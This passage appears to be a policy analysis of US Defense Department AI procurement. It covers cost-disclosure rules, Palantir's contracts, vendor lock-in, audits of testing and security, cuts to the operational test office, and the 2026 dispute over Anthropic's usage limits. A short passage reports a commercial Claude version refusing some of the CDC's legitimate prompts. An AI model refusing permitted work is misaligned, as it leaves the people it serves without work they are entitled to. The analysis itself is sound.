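Congress has narrowed the law considerably. Toh and Ayoub report that it applied to contracts above $100,000 in 1962 and now applies only above $10 million. It also exempts commercial items and nontraditional defense contractors, and does not cover OTAs.

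| Type of purchase | Rival offers to compare | Certified cost data |
|---|---|---|
| Competed standard contract | Yes | Not required if price competition is adequate |
| Sole-source contract above $10 million with a traditional contractor, not commercial | No | Yes |
| Sole-source purchase of a commercial item | No | No |
| Production OTA after a competed prototype | Only from the prototype stage | No |

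A sole-source purchase of a commercial item therefore leaves the government without either check. Officials can still ask for uncertified information, such as what other customers paid. This works reasonably well for ordinary office software but much less well for Maven licenses, which DOD has bought as commercial items. Toh and Ayoub mention that Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine after the engine received commercial status.

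The same problem affects the price of a safety requirement. Suppose the Army asks its current supplier to host a test copy of a model on a classified network and keep each version unchanged for two weeks. The supplier asks for $6 million a year. If cost data showed six engineers at $300,000 each and $700,000 of computing, the total would be $2.5 million, and the Army could reasonably object to paying more than twice that. Without the data, the Army can't tell how much of the price reflects real costs and how much the supplier added because the Army can't switch. An Army official might decide that testing is unaffordable and drop it.

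A rival's offer to do the same for $3 million would be just as useful for answering the question. Commercial sales probably wouldn't be, because few businesses buy a classified copy of a model for testing.

Restoring the old disclosure rules would only partly solve this. If the Army added the test later as a separate $6 million change, that change would still fall below the $10 million threshold. To see the costs, the Army would have to price the test as part of the original contract. Even an overpriced test can be worth buying if it prevents more harm than it costs.

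DOD says the 1962 law slows contracts down. Toh and Ayoub reply that suppliers already track most of these costs and can charge the government for complying. That seems right for large contractors, but compliance also burdens newcomers. GAO found that two Army programs had trouble moving nontraditional companies to standard contracts because of cost-accounting rules.

### Palantir as challenger and incumbent

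Palantir first had to fight for a place in the Army's main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System, a network that analysts use to share intelligence. In 2016 the Army was preparing to buy a new version and planned to pay a contractor to develop the central data platform. Palantir already sold a data platform, but it had no realistic way to offer it because the Army wanted a development project.

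Palantir protested to GAO and lost. It then sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which ruled in October 2016 that the Army had failed to consider, as a 1994 law required, whether a commercial product could meet its needs. The court barred the Army from making the award until it complied, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. Sacra's *Palantir Opens Commercial Procurement Pathway* argues that the case made it easier for newer companies to sell finished products to the military. The Army later chose Palantir for the redesign, in an award that could be worth more than $800 million over ten years, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*.

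The case is good evidence that a challenger can break up an established arrangement. It also shows that a formal competition isn't always a real one, because the Army had planned to take bids on terms that excluded a serious rival. But few small companies could afford two years of litigation against a customer they hoped to win.

Palantir made this argument again in May 2026, when it protested that the Defense Intelligence Agency was refusing to consider a commercial product for its data-analysis system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commercial status first got Palantir into the competition and then spared it from certifying its costs for Maven licenses.

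Maven, which Google had left after employees protested, also grew. By May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS. Palantir says the number of users doubled every six months for more than two years.

On July 31, 2025, the Army combined 75 contracts for Palantir's products into one enterprise agreement, including 15 direct contracts and 60 related ones, such as purchases through resellers. The agreement lasts up to ten years, has a ceiling of $10 billion, and is open to other parts of DOD (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army expected to save money through volume discounts and by no longer paying resellers' fees. Four months earlier, it had abruptly canceled plans for another $10 billion software contract (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy*, 2025).

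DOD can spend up to $10 billion under the agreement, but the Army stressed that it had not committed to spending that amount. Spread over ten years, the ceiling comes to $1 billion a year, slightly more than the $903 million that Palantir earned from defense in fiscal 2025. It therefore appears to allow spending to continue at about the current rate rather than a large increase.

The agreement probably affects leverage more through its structure. The Army now bargains once, as a very large customer, and could obtain a testing clause that covers every order. If it didn't ask for one, it gave up dozens of chances for individual program offices to ask.

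The volume discounts could also make it harder to leave a vendor. Suppose the Army gets 15 percent off all its orders once they reach $500 million a year at list price. It orders $520 million and pays $442 million. If one command then moves $30 million of its orders to a rival, the Army loses the discount and pays $490 million for the rest. It would pay the original vendor $48 million more for fewer orders, on top of whatever the rival charges. A discount that applied only to orders above the threshold would have a much smaller effect, and the Army hasn't said which kind it negotiated.

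In March 2026, Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, arguing that DOD had to make AI-enabled decisions central to its plan for connecting forces across all the services. DOD could in principle replace the supplier of a program of record, but replacing Maven's supplier would mean replacing the software that the budget line is named after. The department's fiscal 2027 request included more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. In March, Toh and Ayoub had put planned spending on the system at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

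### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On August 4, 2026, Feinberg issued a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". He told DOD's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for more money for the period through the end of 2028, according to Vincent (2026) in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping DOD and its main contractors understand delays in producing munitions.

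Wakeman (2026) noted in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg named no contract and cited no legal ground for skipping competition. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* that an agency normally describes its need and then compares suppliers, but here DOD named the supplier first.

The missing legal ground doesn't prove that DOD broke the rules, because the memo only instructs officials. DOD must still sign a contract or place an order before it pays Palantir. A new sole-source contract of this size would need a written justification and approval from a senior procurement executive. But DOD could instead place orders under the Army's 2025 agreement, which other parts of the department may use. The full $243.9 million is about 2.4 percent of that agreement's ceiling.

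The memo could still weaken DOD's position on safety terms. When an official negotiates for a new testing clause, the company would already know from the news that the department's second-ranking leader has told his staff to buy.

DOD said it routinely issues similar funding and planning memos for a wide range of companies. An unnamed official told Vincent that this one reflected the work of Business Operators for National Defense, a program that brings business executives into military purchasing. The official declined to give an example for another company. DOD's claim may well be true, since departments often plan spending around particular suppliers, but an example would have made it much more convincing.

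As of early December 2026, DOD does not appear to have publicly linked any signed contract to the memo. Palantir has won other Army work since then:

- In early September the Army placed $192 million of production orders for TITAN, a ground station that gathers intelligence for targeting. Palantir leads the work, with Anduril handling hardware, according to Smith (2026), in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*.
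- Later that month a Palantir subsidiary won a $48.1 million contract for software to manage ammunition, after a competition. Terrill (2026), in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, reports that it will replace nine older systems.

The various amounts in Palantir's history are easy to confuse, because only some of them are money that DOD has committed.

| Amount | What it is for | What kind of figure it is |
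|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Army enterprise agreement, up to ten years | Ceiling |
| More than $1 billion | Maven contract, as of May 2025 | Ceiling |
| More than $1.5 billion | Wider access to Maven, fiscal 2027 | Budget request |
| $243.9 million | Palantir services through March 2027 | Instruction to provide up to this amount |
| $192 million | TITAN production | Orders placed |
| $3.2 billion | Palantir's work since 2024 | Money obligated |

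The $3.2 billion comes from Wakeman and is the best of these figures for judging how much DOD relies on Palantir. Wakeman found that about half of it involved no competition, so sole-source awards explain only part of Palantir's growth. The rest went through some form of competition.

### The case for buying from one company

Speed is a serious argument for skipping competition, especially during a war. The Congressional Research Service notes that DOD's large competitive purchases took an average of 322 days from invitation to award between fiscal 2019 and 2022. An AI model could be several versions out of date by then. But the Army's ammunition competition took only six weeks, so DOD can compare suppliers quickly. GAO also found that OTAs took from about one to 16 months to award, and DOD's own guide calls it a myth that they are always faster.

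Proven performance is another good reason to keep a system, because years of use are stronger evidence than a company's promises. Replacing a system that has worked well in the field with an unfamiliar one could make errors more likely for a while. But this argument depends on the quality of the military's records, and a system can be popular and fast without anyone having measured how often it misidentifies a target.

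Volume discounts can save money, some of which DOD could spend on testing. A single supplier also can't blame another company's software when something fails. Toh and Ayoub describe a Navy exercise in which drone boats from BlackSea Technologies, running Anduril's software, proved hard to coordinate. The Navy paused operations for safety reasons, and the problem turned out to involve how the two companies' systems worked together. Anduril said it later fixed the problem. One company responsible for both the boats and the software might have found it sooner, but the Navy would still have needed a test to reveal it.

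### What a competition can add to safety

A competition can show the military how safe a system could be. Suppose the Army tests two companies' software on the same 1,000 unseen images, and one makes 20 errors while the other makes 60. If the Army had negotiated with only the second company, it might have thought a 6 percent error rate was normal and written that into the contract as a guarantee.

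The Army could also score what each company charges for test access, how much notice it gives of updates, and how much of its software it lets evaluators inspect. In a sole-source negotiation, the Army can make demands on any of these points, but it has no rival offer to help it judge what is achievable or what price is fair.

The Army can get some of this information in other ways. Testers could buy a few trial licenses for a rival's product or run a freely available model on the same images. The comparison would show that the 6 percent error rate is poor, but the supplier would still know that the Army had no other offer.

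Other safety terms hardly depend on comparing suppliers. A supplier either accepts or refuses a duty to keep logs or to leave a model unchanged during a test. A sole-source buyer can obtain these terms if it pays enough, or if it asks while the supplier still wants something from it. Private negotiation even has an advantage for complicated terms. Officials negotiating an OTA can work through a test plan with the company's engineers, whereas standard competitions generally restrict conversations with bidders preparing offers.

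A lack of competition is fairly weak evidence of low safety standards. Without competition, officials lose a source of information and some leverage, but the result depends on what they ask for in either case. When the Army bought its ammunition software, the criteria it described publicly were combining data from old systems, forecasting, and working with poor connections. It may also have set testing requirements that it didn't mention. If it set none, a sole-source contract with a monthly test on unseen data would have done more for safety than six weeks of competition.

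## What audits show about testing and supplier dependence

Auditors can read contracts that outsiders can't and ask officials why a test never happened, so their reports are the best public evidence on whether dependence on suppliers has weakened the testing of military AI. So far, auditors have attributed weak testing more often to vague requirements, haste and a shortage of experts than to supplier dependence.

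### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

GAO published the broadest of these audits in April 2026. It covers 13 AI purchases at DOD, the Department of Homeland Security, the General Services Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials who worked on them. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army program to build shared AI infrastructure, and targeting software for the XM-30 vehicle. The Army refused to pay the license fees for the targeting software.

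GAO chose purchases that differed from one another, so its results can't be generalized to show how common a problem is across AI programs. It picked the four military purchases using a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at DOD. The audit is more useful for learning what can go wrong and how officials explain it.

GAO also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, and sorted the most common complaints from all five agencies into six areas:

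- finding technical experts
- protecting government data and settling intellectual property rights
- slow purchasing procedures
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before and after the award
- understanding prices and total costs

Vendor lock-in is not on the list, which is fairly weak evidence that officials don't see it as their main obstacle. Dependence on a supplier could be causing the complaints about rights and prices, and an official who chose a supplier may be reluctant to tell an auditor that the agency can't leave that supplier.

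Testing would be hard even with cooperative suppliers. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services vary so much. Someone therefore has to design a test for each use, which takes experts that all five agencies said they lacked.

### Maven's early contracts

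DOD rushed to acquire Maven, so the early contracts lacked requirements it could use to hold suppliers accountable. The officials in charge also had trouble deciding which data rights to ask for. They wanted enough rights to hold competitions later, so the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out the contract language. Afterward, the officials said they still needed more training on intellectual property clauses for AI.

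In GAO's account, these problems could arise without a supplier refusing anything. Weak requirements may even cause lock-in, since an office that doesn't know which rights to request will probably get too few and then find it harder to replace the supplier. The two would then appear together even though lock-in hadn't caused the weak requirements.

Maven's managers improved their contracting by adding performance metrics to follow-on contracts and trying out several vendors under small ones. However, GAO's findings concern NGA's part of Maven, the computer-vision models that detect possible targets in imagery. They show that the government could tighten its terms with companies that supply models, but they offer little evidence about whether DOD could do the same with Palantir, whose platform is harder to replace. GAO also doesn't give the models' test scores, so it isn't clear how much the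 better contracts improved accuracy.

DOD could have made this easier for every program. Its 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for a toolkit with standard contract clauses for testing, monitoring and data rights. DOD was reportedly still developing the toolkit in September 2025, a delay unrelated to any supplier's bargaining power.

### What happened at civilian agencies

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had less power over its AI planning tool, which helped write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. FEMA couldn't require tests after the award, which resembles lock-in, but this was because it faced a deadline and chose to use an existing contract. GAO doesn't report that the vendor exploited high switching costs, and FEMA had stopped using the tool by February 2026.

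Another FEMA purchase shows how an agency can lose a test result that it already has. The agency used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff noticed that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwellings, and they expected it to make more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might never have learned of the weakness. (The Department of Homeland Security later said that FEMA had retired this tool as well.)

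The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials decided that it didn't improve on their existing tools enough to justify the extra cost, and retired it in January 2023, before it entered production. This is what one would hope to see from a buyer with low switching costs. But although the department was free to drop the tool, officials didn't record what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

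The General Services Administration comes closer to continuous competition. Its USAi platform gives federal agencies access to several companies' language models, and officials run the same tests on the models over time. They told GAO they need these tests to judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. A military platform that could switch between models could use the same method to compare their safety. GAO describes the method but not the results, so its account doesn't show whether the competition made any model safer.

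### The Army's headset

The Army repeatedly tested its augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), without deciding what would count as passing. Microsoft built the goggles, which lay information such as maps over a soldier's view. The program's managers wanted soldiers' opinions to guide the design, so they surveyed participants in each of a series of trials. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) examined 56 of the survey questions from an April 2021 trial.

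The auditors found that the Army had never set a minimum level of user acceptance for the headset, so nobody could have judged whether, for example, 55 percent of soldiers recommending it was good enough. They blamed Army policy, which didn't require programs to set a minimum. They warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on headsets that soldiers might not want to use. The inspector general redacted the soldiers' scores.

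User acceptance is only partly a safety measure, since a soldier might dislike the goggles just because they are ugly. But the surveys also asked about mobility, protection and survivability, which do affect safety, because a soldier who can't move or see well in the goggles is in danger.

The Army disputed much of this. It said that acceptance is hard to measure objectively because fatigue, weather and familiarity with older equipment affect soldiers' answers. It added that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. The Army also called the $21.88 billion figure misleading because it was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign countries. It rejected the recommendation for a new policy, arguing that fixed measures could make programs less adaptable.

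The auditors replied that they wanted each program to set its own passing score, and they seem to have the better argument. If soldiers need time to get used to a new device, the Army can survey them after a month of training, or accept a lower score for an early prototype. It can do either and still set a passing score. The Army is right about the ceiling, though, and it eventually spent far less.

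The Army ran the surveys and could have chosen a passing score without Microsoft's permission, so dependence on Microsoft is a poor explanation for the missing standard. Haste may have contributed. The auditors note that in 2020 GAO called the program's initial 24-month schedule aggressive and expected the Army to give up some performance to meet it.

Congress also showed that the government had leverage when it withheld $350 million of the program's 2022 procurement money until the headset had gone through operational testing. The Army eventually turned to another supplier. By October 2025, Anduril had signed a $159 million deal to develop a prototype for the successor program, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Changing course was possible but expensive, because the Army had by then committed well over $1 billion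 to the old headset.

### The memo on Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 the Army awarded Anduril $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On September 5 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure. Chiulli called for treating the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

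The system had fairly basic security problems. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. Those counts don't show how many vulnerabilities an attacker could have used, but the missing log alone was a serious flaw, because investigators could not have found out who had copied a classified file.

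Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could well be true, since the vulnerabilities Chiulli counted were in third-party applications, but Palantir's statement doesn't address who could see which data.

Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) quotes a more specific explanation from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. He said the company had "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", referring to Anduril's software, and that the initial prototype had not included them. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said that many of the problems took only days or weeks to fix. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*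 (Stone, 2025) reports that in early October he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

Haste is the best-supported cause of the cybersecurity deficiencies in the Army's early NGC2 prototype. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli, who wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". If Luckey is right, the security features were available, but the Army and its suppliers built the first version without them. Requiring access controls and logs in that version might have prevented much of the trouble.

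The Army wasn't locked in to Anduril at this point, when the agreement was about two months old. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army had also hired Lockheed Martin by August 2025 to build another prototype. Anduril's agreement would end within a year, and the Army planned a new award for the next phase. A supplier in that position has a strong reason to fix problems quickly. But Anduril might have fixed them for any customer, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

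The evidence that the flaws in the memo were fixed comes from the companies and the Army, which both wanted the program to succeed. GAO's 2026 audit examined the program's schedule, costs and use of soldiers' feedback, but didn't check whether each flaw was gone or compare the two prototypes' security.

The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo for a different reason, saying that writing one was "not how we're going to do business" and that staff should have raised the concerns in a conversation. Though it may well be quicker, a conversation leaves no written record for auditors or for officials who join the program a year later. FEMA lost what it had learned about its damage model this way.

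The Army has since become more committed to Anduril. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose the company to lead the system's shared data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a system built around Lattice, with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said they scan the code of every application and have excluded vendors that couldn't meet the security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically quarantined it.

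These are improvements if the officials' account is accurate. The Army has leverage over application vendors because it has dozens of them and can exclude one that fails a scan. Excluding the company whose software connects all the applications would be much harder, and will become harder as the Army puts the system into more divisions.

### The cuts to the operational test office

Testing may also have weakened since 2025 because DOD has far fewer people to oversee it. In a May 27 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth cut the office (DOT&E) to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that made it harder for the military to field the best systems quickly. He expected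 the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

DOT&E had 126 civilian positions before the memo, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down 89 of the original positions by subject.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
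| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had recovered some positions by January, especially for space and cyber assessment, but hardly any for land warfare.

DOT&E's remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, including some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months, because the memo had stopped the work of the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data. DOT&E had become dependent on a supplier for its test data, and GAO suggested that DOD might need its own repository.

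The office also oversees fewer programs. Its list shrank about 35 percent, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed. The number of programs per civilian employee, a rough measure of workload, rose from 2.5 (265 programs and 106 people) to 5.8 (173 programs and 30 people), then fell to 3.8 by January. These ratios include administrative staff but exclude military staff and contractors. The true increase was probably larger, because the contractors had left too.

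Many newer programs were never on the list. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs in the "middle tier", a faster process for prototypes and proven technology. DOT&E's staff worried that the services could use this process to avoid operational tests, but GAO doesn't identify a program that did so.

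There are some reasons to discount this evidence. People who have just lost most of their colleagues are likely to say that the cuts went too far. DOT&E also mainly oversees tests that others carry out, and organizations such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command still evaluate systems, including NGC2. But DOD has offered little justification for the cuts. Members of Congress who oppose them wrote in an August 2026 letter, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published, that as of May DOD had given no analysis to support them. They added that DOD had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July, which makes it harder for outsiders to see which systems failed their tests.

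The cuts came after Maven's early contracts and the headset audit, so they can't have caused those problems. Chiulli wrote the NGC2 memo about three months after the cuts, but it concerned cybersecurity checks that the Army's own information office carries out. The cuts are a better explanation for any general decline in operational testing since mid-2025. They would weaken testing whether a system had five possible suppliers or only one.

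The cuts could also make lock-in more harmful. With fewer independent test results, a program office has less reason to press its supplier or consider a rival and must rely more on the supplier's own results, which are hard to check.

### What Congress changed in the fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the act, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including support from federally funded research centers. This should help, but the secretary decides how much to request, and Congress still has to provide the money. Senator Warren's office argues that DOD isn't meeting the requirement. The act became law in the second half of December 2025, so it probably had little to do with the positions DOT&E had recovered by January.

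Section 1823 makes it easier to buy commercial technology quickly by expanding the "commercial solutions opening", in which an agency publishes a general call for proposals and chooses among the replies. The military could previously use this procedure only for innovative products and services, but can now use it for any commercial product or service and for some existing noncommercial items. The section doesn't repeal any testing requirement. But the Army used this procedure for both NGC2 prototypes and then signed OTAs, whose testing terms depend on the officials who negotiate them.

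Section 1533 of the act also calls for the framework for assessing AI models across DOD. Together, these provisions support the test office and a common way to assess models, but they also make fast purchases easier.

Other ideas were only proposals when their supporters made them:

- A version of the bill from mid-December 2025 would have held back half of NGC2's development money until the Army sent Congress a report on the program, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress had used the same kind of leverage with the headset.
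- In June 2026 GAO raised the question of whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee middle-tier and classified programs.
- In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for DOD's testing policies, such as involving testers when a program plans its purchases. DOD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The members of Congress who wrote in August 2026 said that it had not yet carried out any of them.

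### The comparison that auditors would need to make

No public audit appears to have compared safety in locked-in programs with safety in programs that could easily change suppliers. None of the audits above describes a supplier refusing a safety test because it knew the military couldn't switch. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence against the lock-in argument, because the auditors were asking other questions.

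GAO or the inspector general could put four questions to every military AI program:

1. Did you ask the supplier for an independent test on cases it had never seen?
2. Did the supplier agree, refuse, or ask for more money?
3. What would it cost to replace the supplier, and how long would it take?
4. If the supplier agreed, did anyone run the test?

The answers would help separate the possible causes. A program that never asked had a problem with its requirements. If the supplier refused and would take three years to replace, lock-in is a plausible explanation. If the supplier agreed but nobody ran the test, the program probably lacked staff or time. DOD has already surveyed more than 200 programs about technical data, so a similar survey seems feasible.

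Auditors would need a lot of programs to get a clear answer. Suppose 60 percent of programs with ready alternatives have an independent test, compared with 40 percent of locked-in programs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of programs needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94.1,

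which rounds up to 95. The total of 190 is nearly as many as the 200 or so activities on DOD's classified list. If the true difference were 60 percent against 50 percent, each group would need about 385 programs, which is more than DOD seems to have. A survey could therefore detect a large effect of lock-in but would probably miss a small one.

Auditors comparing locked-in programs with others should choose programs of similar size, age and urgency. Locked-in programs are likely to be larger and older, with more users and more money for testing, so they might have more tests than small new programs even if lock-in made each test harder to get. Auditors should also record how many testers each program had before and after May 2025. Besides contract clauses, they should examine results, such as the error rate on unseen cases and the number of days a supplier takes to fix a serious flaw.

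Following one program over time would avoid some of these difficulties, and NGC2 is a good candidate. The Army could run the same security tests on Anduril's and Lockheed's prototypes, record how long each company takes to fix any flaws, and repeat this as Lattice spreads to more divisions. If Anduril fixed serious flaws in ten days in 2026 but took 60 days to fix similar ones in 2029, with the same number of testers, this would be fairly good evidence that the Army had lost leverage. The Army would have to start recording the dates now, while it still has two suppliers to compare.

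## The 2026 removal of Anthropic's models from Pentagon systems

In 2026 DOD removed the models of Anthropic, a major AI supplier, from its systems. The removal tests two premises of the lock-in argument: that AI suppliers are hard to replace, and that a buyer with leverage will use it to make systems safer. DOD seems to have replaced Anthropic's models in about seven months, far less than the three years NAVSEA expected it would take to leave a cloud. DOD used its leverage to fight Anthropic's limits on how the models could be used, and there is little public sign that it also asked for more testing.

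### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces defense and intelligence agencies' use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to 2024. DOD vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, DOD used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, which it received through Anthropic's partners.

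The July 2025 agreements gave DOD three other AI suppliers besides Anthropic, but not all four companies' models were ready to do the same classified work. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that all four would help DOD build AI agents for national security missions. But Claude was the first leading model on classified networks, and Michael, DOD's technology chief, later told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake.

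Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In fall 2025, Anthropic and DOD discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, DOD's portal for several companies' models. DOD told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

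On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended this demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into DOD's AI contracts. He also told DOD to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this second instruction could cover technical safeguards, such as a model's refusals, as well as contract terms. She traces the conflict to the strategy, though Lin's account suggests it began a few months earlier.

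Hegseth then threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets DOD exclude a company whose products could expose military systems to threats such as sabotage. The main events took less than two weeks:

- February 24: Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise DOD would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the limits.
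- February 26: Amodei publicly refused.
- February 27: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as DOD six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with DOD.
- March 3: Hegseth made the formal designation. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.
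- March 5: DOD's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all DOD systems within 180 days, or by September 1.

Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. Hegseth told Amodei that DOD had "many other vendors to choose from", but Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended heavily on Claude. If Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready. DOD could therefore plan to stop using Claude within months, but it still needed access in the meantime.

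The threat to Anthropic was also much larger than the loss of one contract. Its 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic still refused to drop the two limits, arguing that doing so would "erode the very purpose" of the company. In the earlier worked example, the supplier gives in if it would lose less by complying than by forfeiting the contract. Anthropic's refusal suggests that some of the losses that matter to a supplier aren't financial, so even a very large threat can fail.

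### What each side argued

DOD's main argument is that officials who answer to an elected president, not a company's executives, should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is itself a concern about lock-in, because a restriction in the only model on a classified network could stop an operation, while the same restriction in one of ten interchangeable products would be a minor inconvenience.

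Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to help sort incoming missiles from harmless objects, and the supplier considers one step autonomous warfare. The crew can't wait for lawyers to settle the question. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said DOD would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. This is probably DOD's best evidence, though it is Michael's own account of a negotiation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

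DOD's fear that Anthropic might disable a model during an operation has much weaker support. In the California case, the government did not dispute that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once DOD has deployed it. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

A model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, without anyone shutting it down. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. A similar refusal during a battle could be serious, but DOD could test for refusals before deployment with realistic requests.

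Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain records of people's movements, purchases and public posts. A few analysts could study only a small number of those people closely, but a model could assemble profiles of millions.

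Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered several times to help DOD move to another supplier. This doesn't look much like hold-up, in which a supplier exploits a customer's difficulty in leaving. Both sides seem to have had reasonable grounds to stop doing business with each other, and Lin agreed that DOD was free to choose another vendor. The lawsuits were about whether the government could also punish Anthropic.

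### Two lawsuits with different results

DOD acted under two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged the actions in two courts.

| | California case | District of Columbia case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Supply-chain law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's actions | April 8: declined to suspend the designation |
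| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for DOD, by 2 to 1 |
| What followed | A permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

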